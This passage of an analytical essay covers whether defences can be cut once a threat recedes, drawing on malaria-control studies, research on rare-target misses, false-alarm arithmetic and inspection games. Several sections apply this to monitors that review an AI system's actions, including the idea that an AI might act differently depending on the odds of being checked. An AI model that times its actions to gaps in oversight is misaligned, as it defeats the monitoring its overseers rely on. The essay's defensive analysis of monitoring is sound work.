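But this low rate does not show that a country can safely drop its defences. Yukich and Chitnis note that Greece, Italy and the United States still sometimes control mosquitoes, often around new cases. Countries that eliminated malaria also differ in many ways from those that only reduced it. One review estimated how easily malaria would spread in 30 countries after elimination, and none of them was in sub-Saharan Africa, where transmission has been heaviest.

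A return can also be too slow for a short study to detect. Yukich and Chitnis found only one published controlled study in which researchers withdrew mosquito control before elimination and reported no resurgence. Malaria there had fallen by nearly 90 per cent after about three years of spraying. Mosquito numbers took about five years to match those in an unsprayed area, and malaria took nearly ten. Anyone who had checked after two years could have concluded that spraying was no longer needed.

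### A one-year pause and a ten-year neglect

On Bioko Island in Equatorial Guinea, where about 270,000 people live, delayed funding negotiations interrupted most malaria control in 2024. Spraying and most bed net distribution stopped, but clinics kept diagnosing and treating patients. In July funders agreed to pay for the main preventive measures again, and spraying restarted in late September.

When vector control on Bioko Island was interrupted for a year, health facilities recorded 15,121 cases, 41 per cent more than the average for the previous three years (Galick, Hergott and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island*). In a yearly household survey, the share of people infected rose from 12.9 to 15.9 per cent. Projecting the earlier trends forward, Galick and colleagues estimated that continued control would have prevented about a quarter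 of the year's cases, or roughly 3,800, with a plausible range from 12 to 36 per cent.

The study had no comparison island, and a new public hospital that opened in January 2024 may have added to the number of recorded cases. But cases fell quickly once spraying resumed, including at the new hospital, so the interruption is the more likely explanation for the rise. By the end of the year, monthly cases were about where they would have been without the interruption. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* reports a similar pattern in Uganda, where malaria returned rapidly after spraying ended and came back under control when spraying resumed.

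Bioko's programme began spraying again only two to three months after the agreement. It had paused for less than a year, so it presumably still had most of its experience and records. Even so, it did not have enough insecticide for the whole island and had to leave out some areas with little malaria and good housing.

Malaria took much longer to return in China's Huai River Basin. The basin was the centre of two epidemics in the 1960s and 1970s, and each time it had more than 90 per cent of the country's cases. By 1987 most of the basin had fewer than one case per 10,000 people a year. Local governments then cut malaria budgets, merged or closed health facilities, and lost experienced staff. Malaria returned in 2003 and peaked in 2006, when the basin had more than 60 per cent of China's cases. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) trace this history through two places, Yongcheng and Guoyang, in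 *Lessons from failure to success on malaria elimination*.

Yongcheng's disease control centre spent an average of 9,820 yuan a year on malaria from 1987 to 1991, equivalent to about $6,400 in 2024. From 1992 to 2002 it spent nothing. In 2024 prices, this saved about 510,000 yuan over 11 years, but the city spent about 3.4 million yuan, nearly seven times as much, fighting the resurgence from 2007 to 2009. Village doctors had stopped considering malaria as a diagnosis, laboratory staff had lost the skill to identify it, and drugs and equipment were short. The basin has had no locally acquired cases since the end of 2012, six years after the peak.

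The cuts may not have caused the whole resurgence. Guoyang cut its malaria budget by only 11 per cent, or 44 per cent after inflation, yet malaria returned there in the same year as in Yongcheng. Perhaps even a partial cut was too much for a small budget, or perhaps infections spread across the region. Liu and colleagues had no comparable area with steady funding to settle this. Their account is better evidence of how much a defender loses during ten quiet years, and how long recovery can take, than of what caused the resurgence.

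Zimbabwe may be going through another such return. It had about 17,000 malaria cases from January to April 2024. In 2025 cuts in foreign aid ended its largest malaria programme early, and cases from January to April roughly doubled from the year before. By mid-April 2026 the year's total had passed 65,000, according to Save the Children's *Aid cuts threaten Zimbabwe’s malaria gains, with cases and deaths surging* (2026). The charity, which had helped run the programme, acknowledges that heavy rain contributed. Cases had also fallen by 77 per cent from 2023 to 2024, so 2024 may have been an unusually good year and a misleading baseline.

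### When withdrawal is safe

Yukich and Chitnis ran about 100,000 computer simulations of a population of 10,000 people to find out when a country can stop controlling mosquitoes. In each simulation, a programme distributed bed nets every three years for nine years, then made one last distribution and supplied no new nets for 20 years. They varied the conditions between simulations and counted it as a resurgence when infections rose well above the number that imported cases could explain.

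Malaria resurged in 55 per cent of the simulations. This is not an estimate of the risk in a typical country, because the simulations give equal weight to each combination of conditions, however common it is. In a quarter of them nobody used nets in the first place, so there was no real defence to withdraw. The differences between conditions are more informative:

| Condition | Favourable value | Resurgences | Unfavourable value | Resurgences |
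|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious bites per adult per year before control | 0.1 | 22% | 5 | 90% |
| Imported infections per 1,000 people per year | 0.1 | 37% | 10 | 69% |
| Share of people using nets during the programme | 80% | 33% | 20% | 53% |
| Share of malaria cases treated effectively | 80% | 45% | 20% | 65% |
| Share of people tested every three months after withdrawal | 20% | 49% | None | 58% |

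Malaria was much less likely to return after withdrawal if the programme had eliminated it first, but it still resurged in 36 per cent of those simulations, compared with 95 per cent of the others.

Keeping the risk below 20 per cent required several favourable conditions at once. Adults had to have been receiving fewer than one infectious bite a year before control began. During the programme, at least 80 per cent of people had to use nets, and clinics had to treat more than half of all cases effectively. Nobody can measure the original number of infectious bites once control has reduced it, so a defender who wants to know later whether it is safe to stop needs to record the threat's initial strength.

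The model leaves out better housing and economic growth, so it may overstate the risk over 20 years. It also leaves out spraying around individual cases, which could make withdrawal safer.

During the campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s, a region could stop general spraying once it had fewer than 5 cases per 10,000 people a year, provided it tested more than 10 per cent of the population annually. Malaria then resurged in too many of these regions, possibly because they had overstated how much testing they did, and WHO lowered the limit to 1 case per 10,000.

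### Spraying only where cases appear

*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of reactive, targeted indoor residual spraying for malaria control* (Bath, Cook and colleagues, 2021) describes a South African trial of targeted spraying, a middle course between routine spraying and none. The researchers divided an area with about 400,000 people into 62 clusters and randomly assigned half to routine spraying and half to targeted spraying. In the routine clusters, seasonal workers sprayed about a third of homes, in the places that seemed most at risk, before and early in each malaria season. In the targeted clusters, teams sprayed only after a clinic reported a locally acquired case. They treated the patient's house and up to eight neighbouring houses within 200 metres.

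The trial, which ran from 2015 to 2017, tested whether the cheaper strategy was worse by less than a margin fixed in advance (a non-inferiority design). The researchers set this margin at 1 extra case per 1,000 people a year because South Africa's elimination plan aimed to bring every area below that rate.

Malaria incidence was 0.95 cases per 1,000 people a year with routine spraying and 1.05 with targeted spraying. The difference of 0.10 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.59, so targeted spraying passed the test. Targeted spraying cost $88,258 a year per 100,000 people, 52 per cent less than the $184,319 for routine spraying. It saved $7,845 for each additional year of healthy life lost to malaria, and that money could buy two or three years of healthy life elsewhere in South Africa's health system.

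However, the margin of one extra case per 1,000 people was generous. Bath and colleagues had planned for an incidence of 2.2, but the actual incidence was so low that the margin would have allowed it to roughly double. The confidence interval extends to an increase of about 60 per cent. Two seasons are also too short to detect a return as slow as the one that took nearly ten years.

Local cases across the whole area rose from 20 in the first year to 685 in the second, with more than half of the second year's cases in May 2017. In Mpumalanga, the province with most of the clusters, targeted teams sprayed 132 structures in the first year and 6,163 in the second. Some of the spraying was late, which may have let the disease spread further. On the second year's data alone, targeted spraying did not pass the trial's test at its main standard of evidence, but the trial was too small to judge single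 years reliably. Bath and colleagues conclude that a targeted strategy needs enough standby teams for unexpected surges.

Routine spraying did not adapt well either. Managers decided where to spray partly from the previous season's cases, so after the quiet first year they sprayed about 30 per cent fewer structures in Mpumalanga, just before malaria increased. A defence based on last year's cases can shrink just before the threat returns, even if nobody decides to give it up.

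Despite the saving, the targeted strategy kept much of the old programme. Clinics still had to test every patient with a fever and report confirmed cases within a day. The cost estimate also assumed that the permanent staff who led the spraying campaigns would keep their jobs. Most of the saving came from seasonal workers, insecticide, transport and equipment, which a programme can probably replace faster than experienced managers.

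### How quickly a response must come

*Effectiveness of reactive focal mass drug administration and reactive focal vector control* (Hsiang, Ntuku and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in northern Namibia that added measures around detected cases to routine spraying, whereas the South African trial replaced routine spraying. The researchers made two comparisons across 56 clusters: extra spraying near a case versus none, and giving neighbours malaria drugs without a test versus testing them first.

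Incidence was 30.2 cases per 1,000 people a year with the extra spraying and 38.9 without it, but the difference could have been due to chance. After adjusting for several differences between the clusters, Hsiang and colleagues estimated a reduction of 52 per cent. This estimate is less reliable because some of those differences, such as response times, arose after the random assignment. Gimnig, Steinhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Malaria Transmission through Reactive Indoor Residual Spraying*, preferred the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which adjusted only for earlier incidence. It showed a 35 per cent reduction in incidence, which could still have been due to chance, and a clear 68 per cent reduction in the share of people infected.

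Gimnig and colleagues did not combine the two trials because the comparisons were so different. In June 2022, WHO used their review, which it had commissioned, as the basis for recommending targeted spraying in places close to elimination or trying to prevent a return. The costs also depend on the comparison, because targeted responses save money only if they replace other measures. Ntuku, Smith-Gueye and colleagues (2022) found in *Cost and cost effectiveness of reactive case detection (RACD)* that clusters in Namibia with extra spraying cost 1.7 times as much as those without.

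In one version of Yukich and Chitnis's model, parasites need ten days inside a mosquito before it can infect anyone, so spraying within a few days can kill many mosquitoes before they become dangerous. In Namibia, the median response came 13 to 14 days after a case was reported, by which time some of the mosquitoes had probably infected other people. Bath and colleagues recommend investigating a case within 48 hours.

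Neither trial shows how much a faster response would help, because neither randomly assigned teams to respond at different speeds. In the Namibian data, slower responses were associated with lower infection rates, probably because of other differences between the clusters. Hsiang and colleagues say only that the long delays could have made their measures less effective.

The trial shows how easily an outbreak can overwhelm a response team. It was supposed to start in 2016, but an outbreak that year left the team unable to carry out the measures or collect complete data. The researchers discarded the year's results, hired more staff and started again. Even then, 12 per cent of eligible cases were not reached within five weeks.

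China has shown that fast responses are possible when cases are few. Its programme requires a report within one day, an investigation within three and a local response within seven. In one evaluation that Gimnig and colleagues cite, health workers met these targets for 100, 98 and 96 per cent of cases.

### Safe reductions and unsafe withdrawals

The South African trial and the neglect in the Huai River Basin both involved large cuts while malaria was rare. South Africa's targeted teams stopped most spraying but could still find cases and spray around them. In the Huai River Basin, local governments let detection and treatment decline along with prevention. A defender should therefore cut routine coverage first and detection last, because detection determines when the remaining defences respond. Detection must also trigger a response that can grow many times over within a season.

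A programme that reduces its defences also needs to decide when to restore them. Bath and colleagues calculated that targeted spraying would stop being the better use of money once incidence exceeded 2.0 to 2.7 cases per 1,000 people a year. A programme could restore routine spraying at a threshold like this, and ideally start hiring and training the workers at a lower one.

These conditions are under pressure in southern Africa. In Mpumalanga, malaria cases in January 2026 were four times as high as a year earlier, according to TerraDaily's *As climate shifts, malaria gains ground in southern Africa*, which emphasises rain and rising temperatures. Jaishree Raman, who worked on the South African trial, writes in allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) that cases across the region have increased over the past two years. According to allAfrica, at least 21 countries have reported cancelling or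 reducing important malaria work such as surveillance, which is needed to make other cuts safe.

The speed at which malaria returns cannot be used to predict how quickly other threats will return, because it varies even between places. Malaria came back within about a year at Garki, took roughly a decade in the Huai River Basin, and has not returned to Taiwan. These differences depend on local mosquitoes, imported infections and what remains of the programme, which have no direct equivalents in a war or a software failure. Malaria also spreads over weeks, so even a slow health service has some time to react. The parasite does not plan its return, although both it and the mosquitoes can evolve resistance.

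The method used in South Africa may apply more widely than the numbers it produced. A defender who doesn't know how fast a threat would return can reduce the defence in a few randomly chosen places, keep watching all of them equally closely, and decide beforehand how much extra harm would end the experiment. In South Africa, an independent committee monitored cases, deaths and delays in spraying. Such an experiment is acceptable only if a return in one place would do limited harm and the defender could stop it from spreading.

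## Whether people notice a threat that has become rare

By the time malaria returned to the Huai River Basin, village doctors there no longer considered it as a diagnosis. A defender who has released capacity, or kept only a small core, relies on somebody recognising the threat when it returns. Britain saw Germany rearm and lost most of its time deciding what to do, but other defenders may not notice the threat. Psychologists have studied a simple version of this problem, in which people search hundreds of images for a target that rarely appears.

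### The low-prevalence effect

In the best-known experiment, volunteers searched for targets in simulated images of X-rayed baggage (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*). They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the share of images that contain a target.

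Detection seems to get even worse as targets become rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared, so people who regularly catch common problems can still miss a rare one.

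### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, distinguished two reasons people miss targets more often when they are rare. People want more evidence before they say a target is present, and they give up searching sooner.

Signal detection theory explains the stricter threshold. It separates a watcher's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from harmless things, from their threshold, or criterion, which is how much evidence they require before raising the alarm. Suppose a watcher scores each image by how dangerous it looks. Harmless images score 0 on average and dangerous ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A watcher who raises the alarm at any score above 1 misses 16 per cent of the dangerous images and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of the harmless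 ones. This threshold gives the fewest errors if half the images are dangerous. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, the threshold with the fewest errors is about 3.3, and a watcher who uses it misses 90 per cent of the dangerous images.

That watcher is still right 99 times in 100, so becoming stricter is a sensible way to make fewer mistakes overall. But it is a poor strategy when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold for the rare targets is 1 again.

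A shorter search causes a different kind of miss, in which the watcher never looks at the target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for letters. Without any help, the students missed 32 per cent of the targets, and in more than half of these misses their eyes never landed on the target. Airport screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image, so they have little time to spare (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, 2019).

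Most of the obvious remedies have failed to remove the effect. According to Becker and colleagues' review of earlier work, the failed remedies include making people wait before answering, showing them the image in two halves, filming them, and pointing out the areas they had not yet looked at. Adding a second searcher helped in one study but not in another.

### Trained screeners and radiologists

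Most participants in these experiments were students, who lose nothing by missing a letter. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists at work in a hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work were found by all six.

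The two settings differed in awareness as well as prevalence, since the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should be more motivated when they believe a real patient is involved, which would make them miss fewer cancers at work. A stricter threshold at work probably explains only part of the difference in missed cancers. It should have reduced false alarms substantially, but they fell only from 27 to 20 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. A rough calculation from these averages puts sensitivity at about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 at work.

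Training does not seem to stop people from missing targets more often when they are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

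Quiet periods probably harm detection more than these experiments suggest. Participants usually practise just before they start, whereas laboratory staff in the Huai River Basin had lost the skill of identifying malaria after years without practice.

### Feedback can make watchers stricter

Caruso and colleagues compared searches in which 1 to 30 per cent of trials had a target with searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), which makes misses more likely, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was larger by almost another standard deviation in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right, although one might expect such feedback to reduce misses.

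A likely explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was the right answer. Feedback may be even more lopsided for people watching for a threat that has receded, because they hear from investigators about each false alarm but can't learn of a miss until the harm appears.

The estimate for feedback is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.9, and it comes mainly from comparing different studies. Individual experiments on road hazards and cancer cells found effects in the same direction. The average shift of 1.8 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. Few studies used a prevalence below 1 per cent, though many receded threats would be that rare.

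Watchers can also raise more false alarms when a threat becomes rare. When people sort items one at a time without feedback, and one category becomes rarer, they tend to widen it to include milder cases. A team looking for dangerous behaviour could therefore start reporting harmless oddities during a quiet period.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, used false feedback to try to lower people's threshold for reporting a cancer. They showed 60 untrained people mammograms, 4 per cent of which contained a cancer, and falsely told a third of the people that they were missing about 40 per cent of cancers when most people missed 20 per cent. That group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback but raised more false alarms, and it was no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In another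 of their experiments, people who were reminded of the task's medical importance also missed fewer cancers, and an employer could use such reminders without deceiving anyone.

### Inserting known targets

A more promising method is to insert probes, which are known targets, among the real cases. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each block had 250 real displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T. In one block, half the students also got 50 probes scattered among the real displays. Every probe contained a T, which the computer circled after the student answered. The other students got 50 extra displays together in the middle of the block, 25 of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays.

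The gains were moderate. The share of real targets that students found rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent in the eye-tracking experiment, and from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent in another experiment with 81 students. False alarms did not increase in any of the four experiments. The main drawback was the extra time, since probes made up a sixth of the displays in the first experiment and a quarter in the others. In three of the experiments, students also took about 5 to 8 per cent longer over real displays without a target.

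However, probes improved detection only of the targets they contained. In an experiment with 160 students and two possible targets, a T and an O, detection improved by 0.8 standard deviations for a target that appeared in every probe but did not improve for one that never appeared in a probe. Students looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often in the probes, which may explain the difference. Inserting only copies of the last attack may therefore not help defenders detect a new kind.

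Probes may also cause more false alarms when harmless and dangerous things look alike. The students had little chance to raise false alarms, because a T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) used fainter targets and compared two arrangements with the same workload for the first readers. In one, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and added known targets raised prevalence from 4 to 44 per cent. The known targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that readers became better at telling targets from harmless images, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. However, they also cite studies in which short bursts of frequent targets did improve this ability in baggage screeners and in specialists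 who check cell samples for cervical cancer.

Many countries already require airports to do something similar, using software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Becker and colleagues found that detection rose at airports that adopted the software. According to a guide from CREST, a British centre for security research, the fakes may not yet look real enough to change screeners' sense of how common threats are.

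### When almost every alarm is false

Software avoids the human problem of boredom, but when a threat is rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a program checks the actions of an AI system, and one action in 100,000 is dangerous. The program detects 99 per cent of dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10 million actions, 100 are dangerous, and the program flags 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 100 false alarms for each true one.

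The general formula for the chance that an alarm is true comes from Bayes' rule:

*chance that an alarm is true = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))*

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of actions that are dangerous), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The result in the example is just under 1 per cent. Perfect detection would barely change it, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about 9 per cent.

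Only about 1 per cent of these alarms are for dangerous actions. When targets were that rare, volunteers tested by Wolfe and colleagues missed 30 per cent of them. If the people reviewing the alarms missed the same share, they would recognise only 69 of the 100 dangerous actions, even though the software flags 99.

A second automatic check can help a great deal. Suppose it passes on 95 per cent of the true alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones, and each alarm that remains takes a person five minutes to review:

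| Checks before human review | Alarms to review | True alarms among them | Share that are true | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,099 | 99 | 1% | 842 |
| Two, with mostly different errors | 294 | 94 | 32% | 25 |
| Two, with the same error on half the false alarms | 5,094 | 94 | 2% | 425 |

The second check loses five dangerous actions, but the reviewers may still find more. If they miss about 10 per cent of the rest when a third of the alarms are true, which would fit the baggage results, they recognise 85 dangerous actions instead of 69. If their working hours stay the same, they also have 34 times as long for each alarm.

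The last row of the table shows what happens when both checks make similar mistakes. Two versions of the same program, reading the same record, will probably flag many of the same harmless actions. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as what an action changed in the system instead of how the AI described it. Pairs of human reviewers have the same weakness. Chen and Howe note from earlier research that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

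### Dividing a budget when sensors are unreliable

The quality of detection also affects how much a defender should spend on preventing attacks and how much on cleaning up afterwards. Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025), in *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals*, model a defender of several computers who first spends part of a budget on prevention. If an attacker puts effort *Y* into a computer and the defender spends *x* on protecting it, the attack succeeds with probability

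*Y / (Y + x)*

A sensor on each computer then reports whether the attack succeeded, with known rates of detection and false alarm. The defender uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability that each computer is compromised, and divides the rest of the budget accordingly. Spending more on clean-up shortens the recovery, with diminishing returns. The defender aims to minimise the expected time that computers stay compromised, weighted by their importance.

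The main result is that better sensors move the best division of the budget towards prevention. A defender with a poor sensor wastes much of the clean-up money on healthy computers, so a smaller clean-up budget is enough when a good sensor shows which ones are damaged.

An invented example shows how far the optimum moves. Two equally important computers share a budget of 10 units, and a compromised computer that gets *r* units of clean-up takes 1 + 10/(1 + *r*) days to recover. The model's formulas then give these results:

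| Attacker's effort on each computer | Best share for prevention with a useless sensor | Best share with a perfect sensor | Saving from the perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (strong attack) | 30% | 40% | 8% |
| 0.1 (weak attack) | 66% | 65% | 30% |

With the perfect sensor, the defender does best to move a tenth of the budget to prevention against the strong attack. Against the weak attack, the best division hardly changes, and shifts slightly away from prevention. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues nevertheless present the shift towards prevention as a general rule. They also conclude that sensors help mainly by encouraging prevention, but in this example the perfect sensor would save 7 per cent against the strong attack even if the defender kept the old division. Most of the benefit comes from cleaning up the right computer.

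Sensors are worth more against the weak attack because without them the defender would not know which computer to clean up. A sensor adds little when both computers are probably compromised. In a simulation by Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues, a perfect sensor was most valuable when a computer had roughly a 10 per cent chance of being compromised. This supports spending on detection after a threat has receded, as long as its return is still plausible.

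The model assumes that attackers do not adapt, that the defender knows how often the sensors are wrong, and that these error rates are fixed. The last assumption is doubtful if the sensors are people, because better prevention makes successful attacks rarer, and people may then miss a larger share of them. A defender who moved money to prevention because detection was good should therefore retest detection afterwards.

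### What to measure in quiet periods

A year without alarms looks the same whether the threat is absent or the watchers are missing it. Real cases are too few to show which is true. In the example of the AI system, the one dangerous action that the software misses is among almost 10 million harmless ones, so checking a random sample would almost certainly miss it too. The defender has to insert known cases and count how many the watchers catch.

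Inserting more cases gives a more precise estimate of how often threats are missed. If watchers miss 30 per cent of 50 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower. Software that catches all of 300 cases probably misses no more than 1 per cent of similar ones. The cases should include every kind of threat that the defender worries about, especially kinds that nobody has seen for years. They should also pass through every step, from the software to the person who can order a response. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals insert such cases as a routine audit. For their study, they had to invent names and patient numbers and keep the cases out of the official records.

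The defender should also record how long it takes for somebody to act on an inserted case, because the timing rule depends on this delay. Suppose a returning threat gives one sign a week. Watchers who miss 30 per cent of signs add three days to the delay on average, and those who miss 73 per cent, as the Airport Scanner players did with the rarest items, add 19. Each day of delay costs $1 million a year in the earlier example, so the better watchers would save $16 million a year. The difference could be larger, because someone who dismisses the first sign may dismiss the next for the same reason.

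Some useful measurements need no inserted cases, such as how long watchers spend on the items they pass as harmless. If that time keeps falling, they may be giving up their searches too early. A short test can also help to choose the watchers. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) gave 141 students 54 displays, half with a target. Students who did well on these also tended to do well when only one display in ten had a target, with a correlation of 0.67.

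A fall in false alarms may mean that the watchers have become better at telling harmless cases from dangerous ones, or that they now want more evidence before they report anything. If they have only become stricter, they will also catch fewer of the inserted cases.

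## Whether the threat chooses when to return

An opponent can study the defences and wait until they are weak. Airport screeners rarely see a weapon, partly because people who might bring one expect a search. If an airport stopped screening, weapons would probably not stay rare. Malaria also returns when control stops, but not through planning. Storms and earthquakes arrive by chance, whatever the defender does.

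A long quiet period is weaker evidence that a threat has gone when the threat is an opponent than when it is a chance hazard. Suppose a defender has checked for violations for 20 years and found none. Perhaps nobody wanted to commit one, or the checks deterred everyone who did. Both explanations predict 20 years without violations, so a defender who thought them equally likely at the start should still think so. Now suppose a valley either has a 5 per cent chance of flooding each year or never floods, and both seemed equally likely at first. After 20 years without a flood, the probability that the valley is prone to flooding falls from 50 to 26 per cent.

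### A simple inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to stop somebody from breaking a rule. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), researchers have applied these games to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion.

Suppose an opponent gains 1 from a violation that nobody checks and loses 9 from one that a check catches. Complying brings 0. If the defender checks with probability *p*, a violation brings the opponent on average

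*(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p*

This is negative when *p* is above 10 per cent, so checking slightly more than one time in ten is enough to deter violations. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. This holds only if a check catches every violation. If checkers miss 30 per cent of violations, as the volunteers searching for the rarest targets did, the defender has to check more than 14 per cent of the time.

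Suppose also that each check costs the defender 1, and that an unchecked violation does 20 units of harm, all of which a check would prevent:

| | Opponent complies | Opponent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender checks | Defender −1, opponent 0 | Defender −1, opponent −9 |
| Defender does not check | Both 0 | Defender −20, opponent +1 |

If the defender is sure the opponent will comply, its best choice is not to check. But if the opponent expects no check, its best choice is to violate, which gives the defender a reason to check again, so neither side can settle on a fixed choice. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the defender checks 10 per cent of the time and the opponent violates 5 per cent of the time. At that rate of violation, the defender loses an average of 1 per period whether or not it checks.

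If the defender commits to checking slightly more than 10 per cent of the time, regardless of the record, the opponent complies. The defender's only loss then comes from the checks, at a little over 0.1 per period. Its average loss falls by about nine tenths, although it checks almost as often as before. The commitment matters because each check on a compliant opponent looks like a waste.

### The temptation to stop

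After 100 quiet periods and about ten checks that found nothing, an official might propose halving the rate of checks to 5 per cent. This would save about 0.05 per period, but the opponent would then gain an average of 0.5 from each violation. An opponent who noticed the change and violated in every period until caught would succeed 19 times on average and do 380 units of harm. It would take about 7,600 periods of savings to offset that harm.

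If violations happened by chance at a fixed rate, the same cut would raise the share that went unchecked only from 90 to 95 per cent. A cut that would do little damage against a chance hazard can therefore cause deterrence to collapse.

A visible limit on the number of inspections creates a similar problem. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the opponent can count them. Suppose there is one inspection for ten periods, with the gains and losses above. The inspector's best plan is to choose the period at random, with probability 1/19 for each of the first nine periods and 10/19 for the last. If the inspector can commit to this plan, the opponent complies until the inspection and then violates in every remaining period, for an average of about 2.4 violations. The low odds in the early periods are enough to deter the opponent because getting caught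 ends the game, so the opponent would also lose the chance to violate without risk later.

If the defender instead decides at random in each period whether to inspect, with a probability just over 10 per cent, this also uses about one inspection in ten periods on average. It deters throughout, because the opponent never knows that the checks are over. However, the defender will need two or more inspections in about a quarter of ten-period runs, so the budget must allow for them. Von Stengel suggests, as a possible extension of the model, that an inspection treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number.

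The inspector usually doesn't learn whether a violation took place in an unchecked period. In von Stengel's model this doesn't matter, provided the penalty is proportional to what the opponent would have gained from the violation. The best probability of a check then depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, not on how many violations have already succeeded.

### Making the commitment credible

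A promise to keep checking is worth little if an organisation can cancel it at the next budget review. In von Stengel's inspection game with commitment, the inspector uses a "roulette wheel" with verifiable odds to decide when to inspect, and so cannot quietly skip checks that seem pointless. An organisation could publish the odds, keep the dates secret, have an outsider run the draw, and fund the checks for several years at a time.

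Regular inspections also work in some settings. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study an inspector who wants an agent to maintain compliance and report lapses. If the inspector cannot commit to a policy in advance, her best arrangement is to inspect at regular intervals, pausing while the agent is reporting a lapse and paying fines. She would still do better if she could commit to random inspections. In their model, compliance breaks down at a random time, so a scheduled inspection can find a lapse that began earlier. A smuggler who needs only one unwatched night could use a published timetable to choose it.

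Concern for the future cannot replace commitment. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2008) modelled one long-serving police officer facing many short-sighted offenders, and found that a forward-looking officer might tolerate more violations than one who thinks only of today.

### What the opponent must know and want

The 10 per cent threshold works only for an opponent who knows the odds, cares about the penalty and can choose whether to act.

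An opponent who doesn't know how often checks happen cannot respond to their frequency, so secret checks catch people but deter few. For the same reason, violations may not return immediately after the defender secretly stops checking, and a few months without violations are weak evidence that stopping was safe.

The threshold also rises quickly as the penalty falls. Deterring an opponent who loses only 1 when caught takes a 50 per cent chance of a check, and an opponent with nothing to lose cannot be deterred at all. Against such an opponent, checks are useful only for the violations they stop. Similarly, random review of an AI system's activity can deter violations only if the system's behaviour depends on the chance and consequences of detection.

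If a defender is likely to cut back, a patient opponent is more dangerous than one who must act this week or never, because the patient one can wait for checks to end. Suppose an unchecked violation is worth 1 today and loses 5 per cent of its value with each period of waiting. If the opponent expects checks to end in ten periods, waiting until then is worth 0.6 today, while violating now, with a 10 per cent chance of a check, is worth nothing.

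A patient opponent also makes experiments less reliable. The South African malaria trial could reduce spraying in randomly chosen places and compare the results because mosquitoes did not know about the trial. But an opponent who learns of such an experiment can behave well until the defender removes the checks everywhere.

### Extra police in London

The best evidence that real offenders respond to defences comes from sudden changes in policing unrelated to local crime. Ordinary comparisons between areas are misleading because police go where crime is high. In 2005–06, areas of England and Wales with 10 per cent more police per person had about 8 per cent more crime (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2008, *Panic on the Streets of London*).

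On 7 July 2005, four bombs exploded on London's public transport, and four more failed to detonate two weeks later. For six weeks after the first attack, the police put many more officers on the streets of five central boroughs, especially around stations and major public spaces. Police time there rose to 242 hours a week per 1,000 residents, from 169 in the same weeks of 2004. Officers worked overtime, so the other 27 boroughs kept about as much police time as before. Relative to those boroughs, police hours in the centre rose by about 35 per cent.

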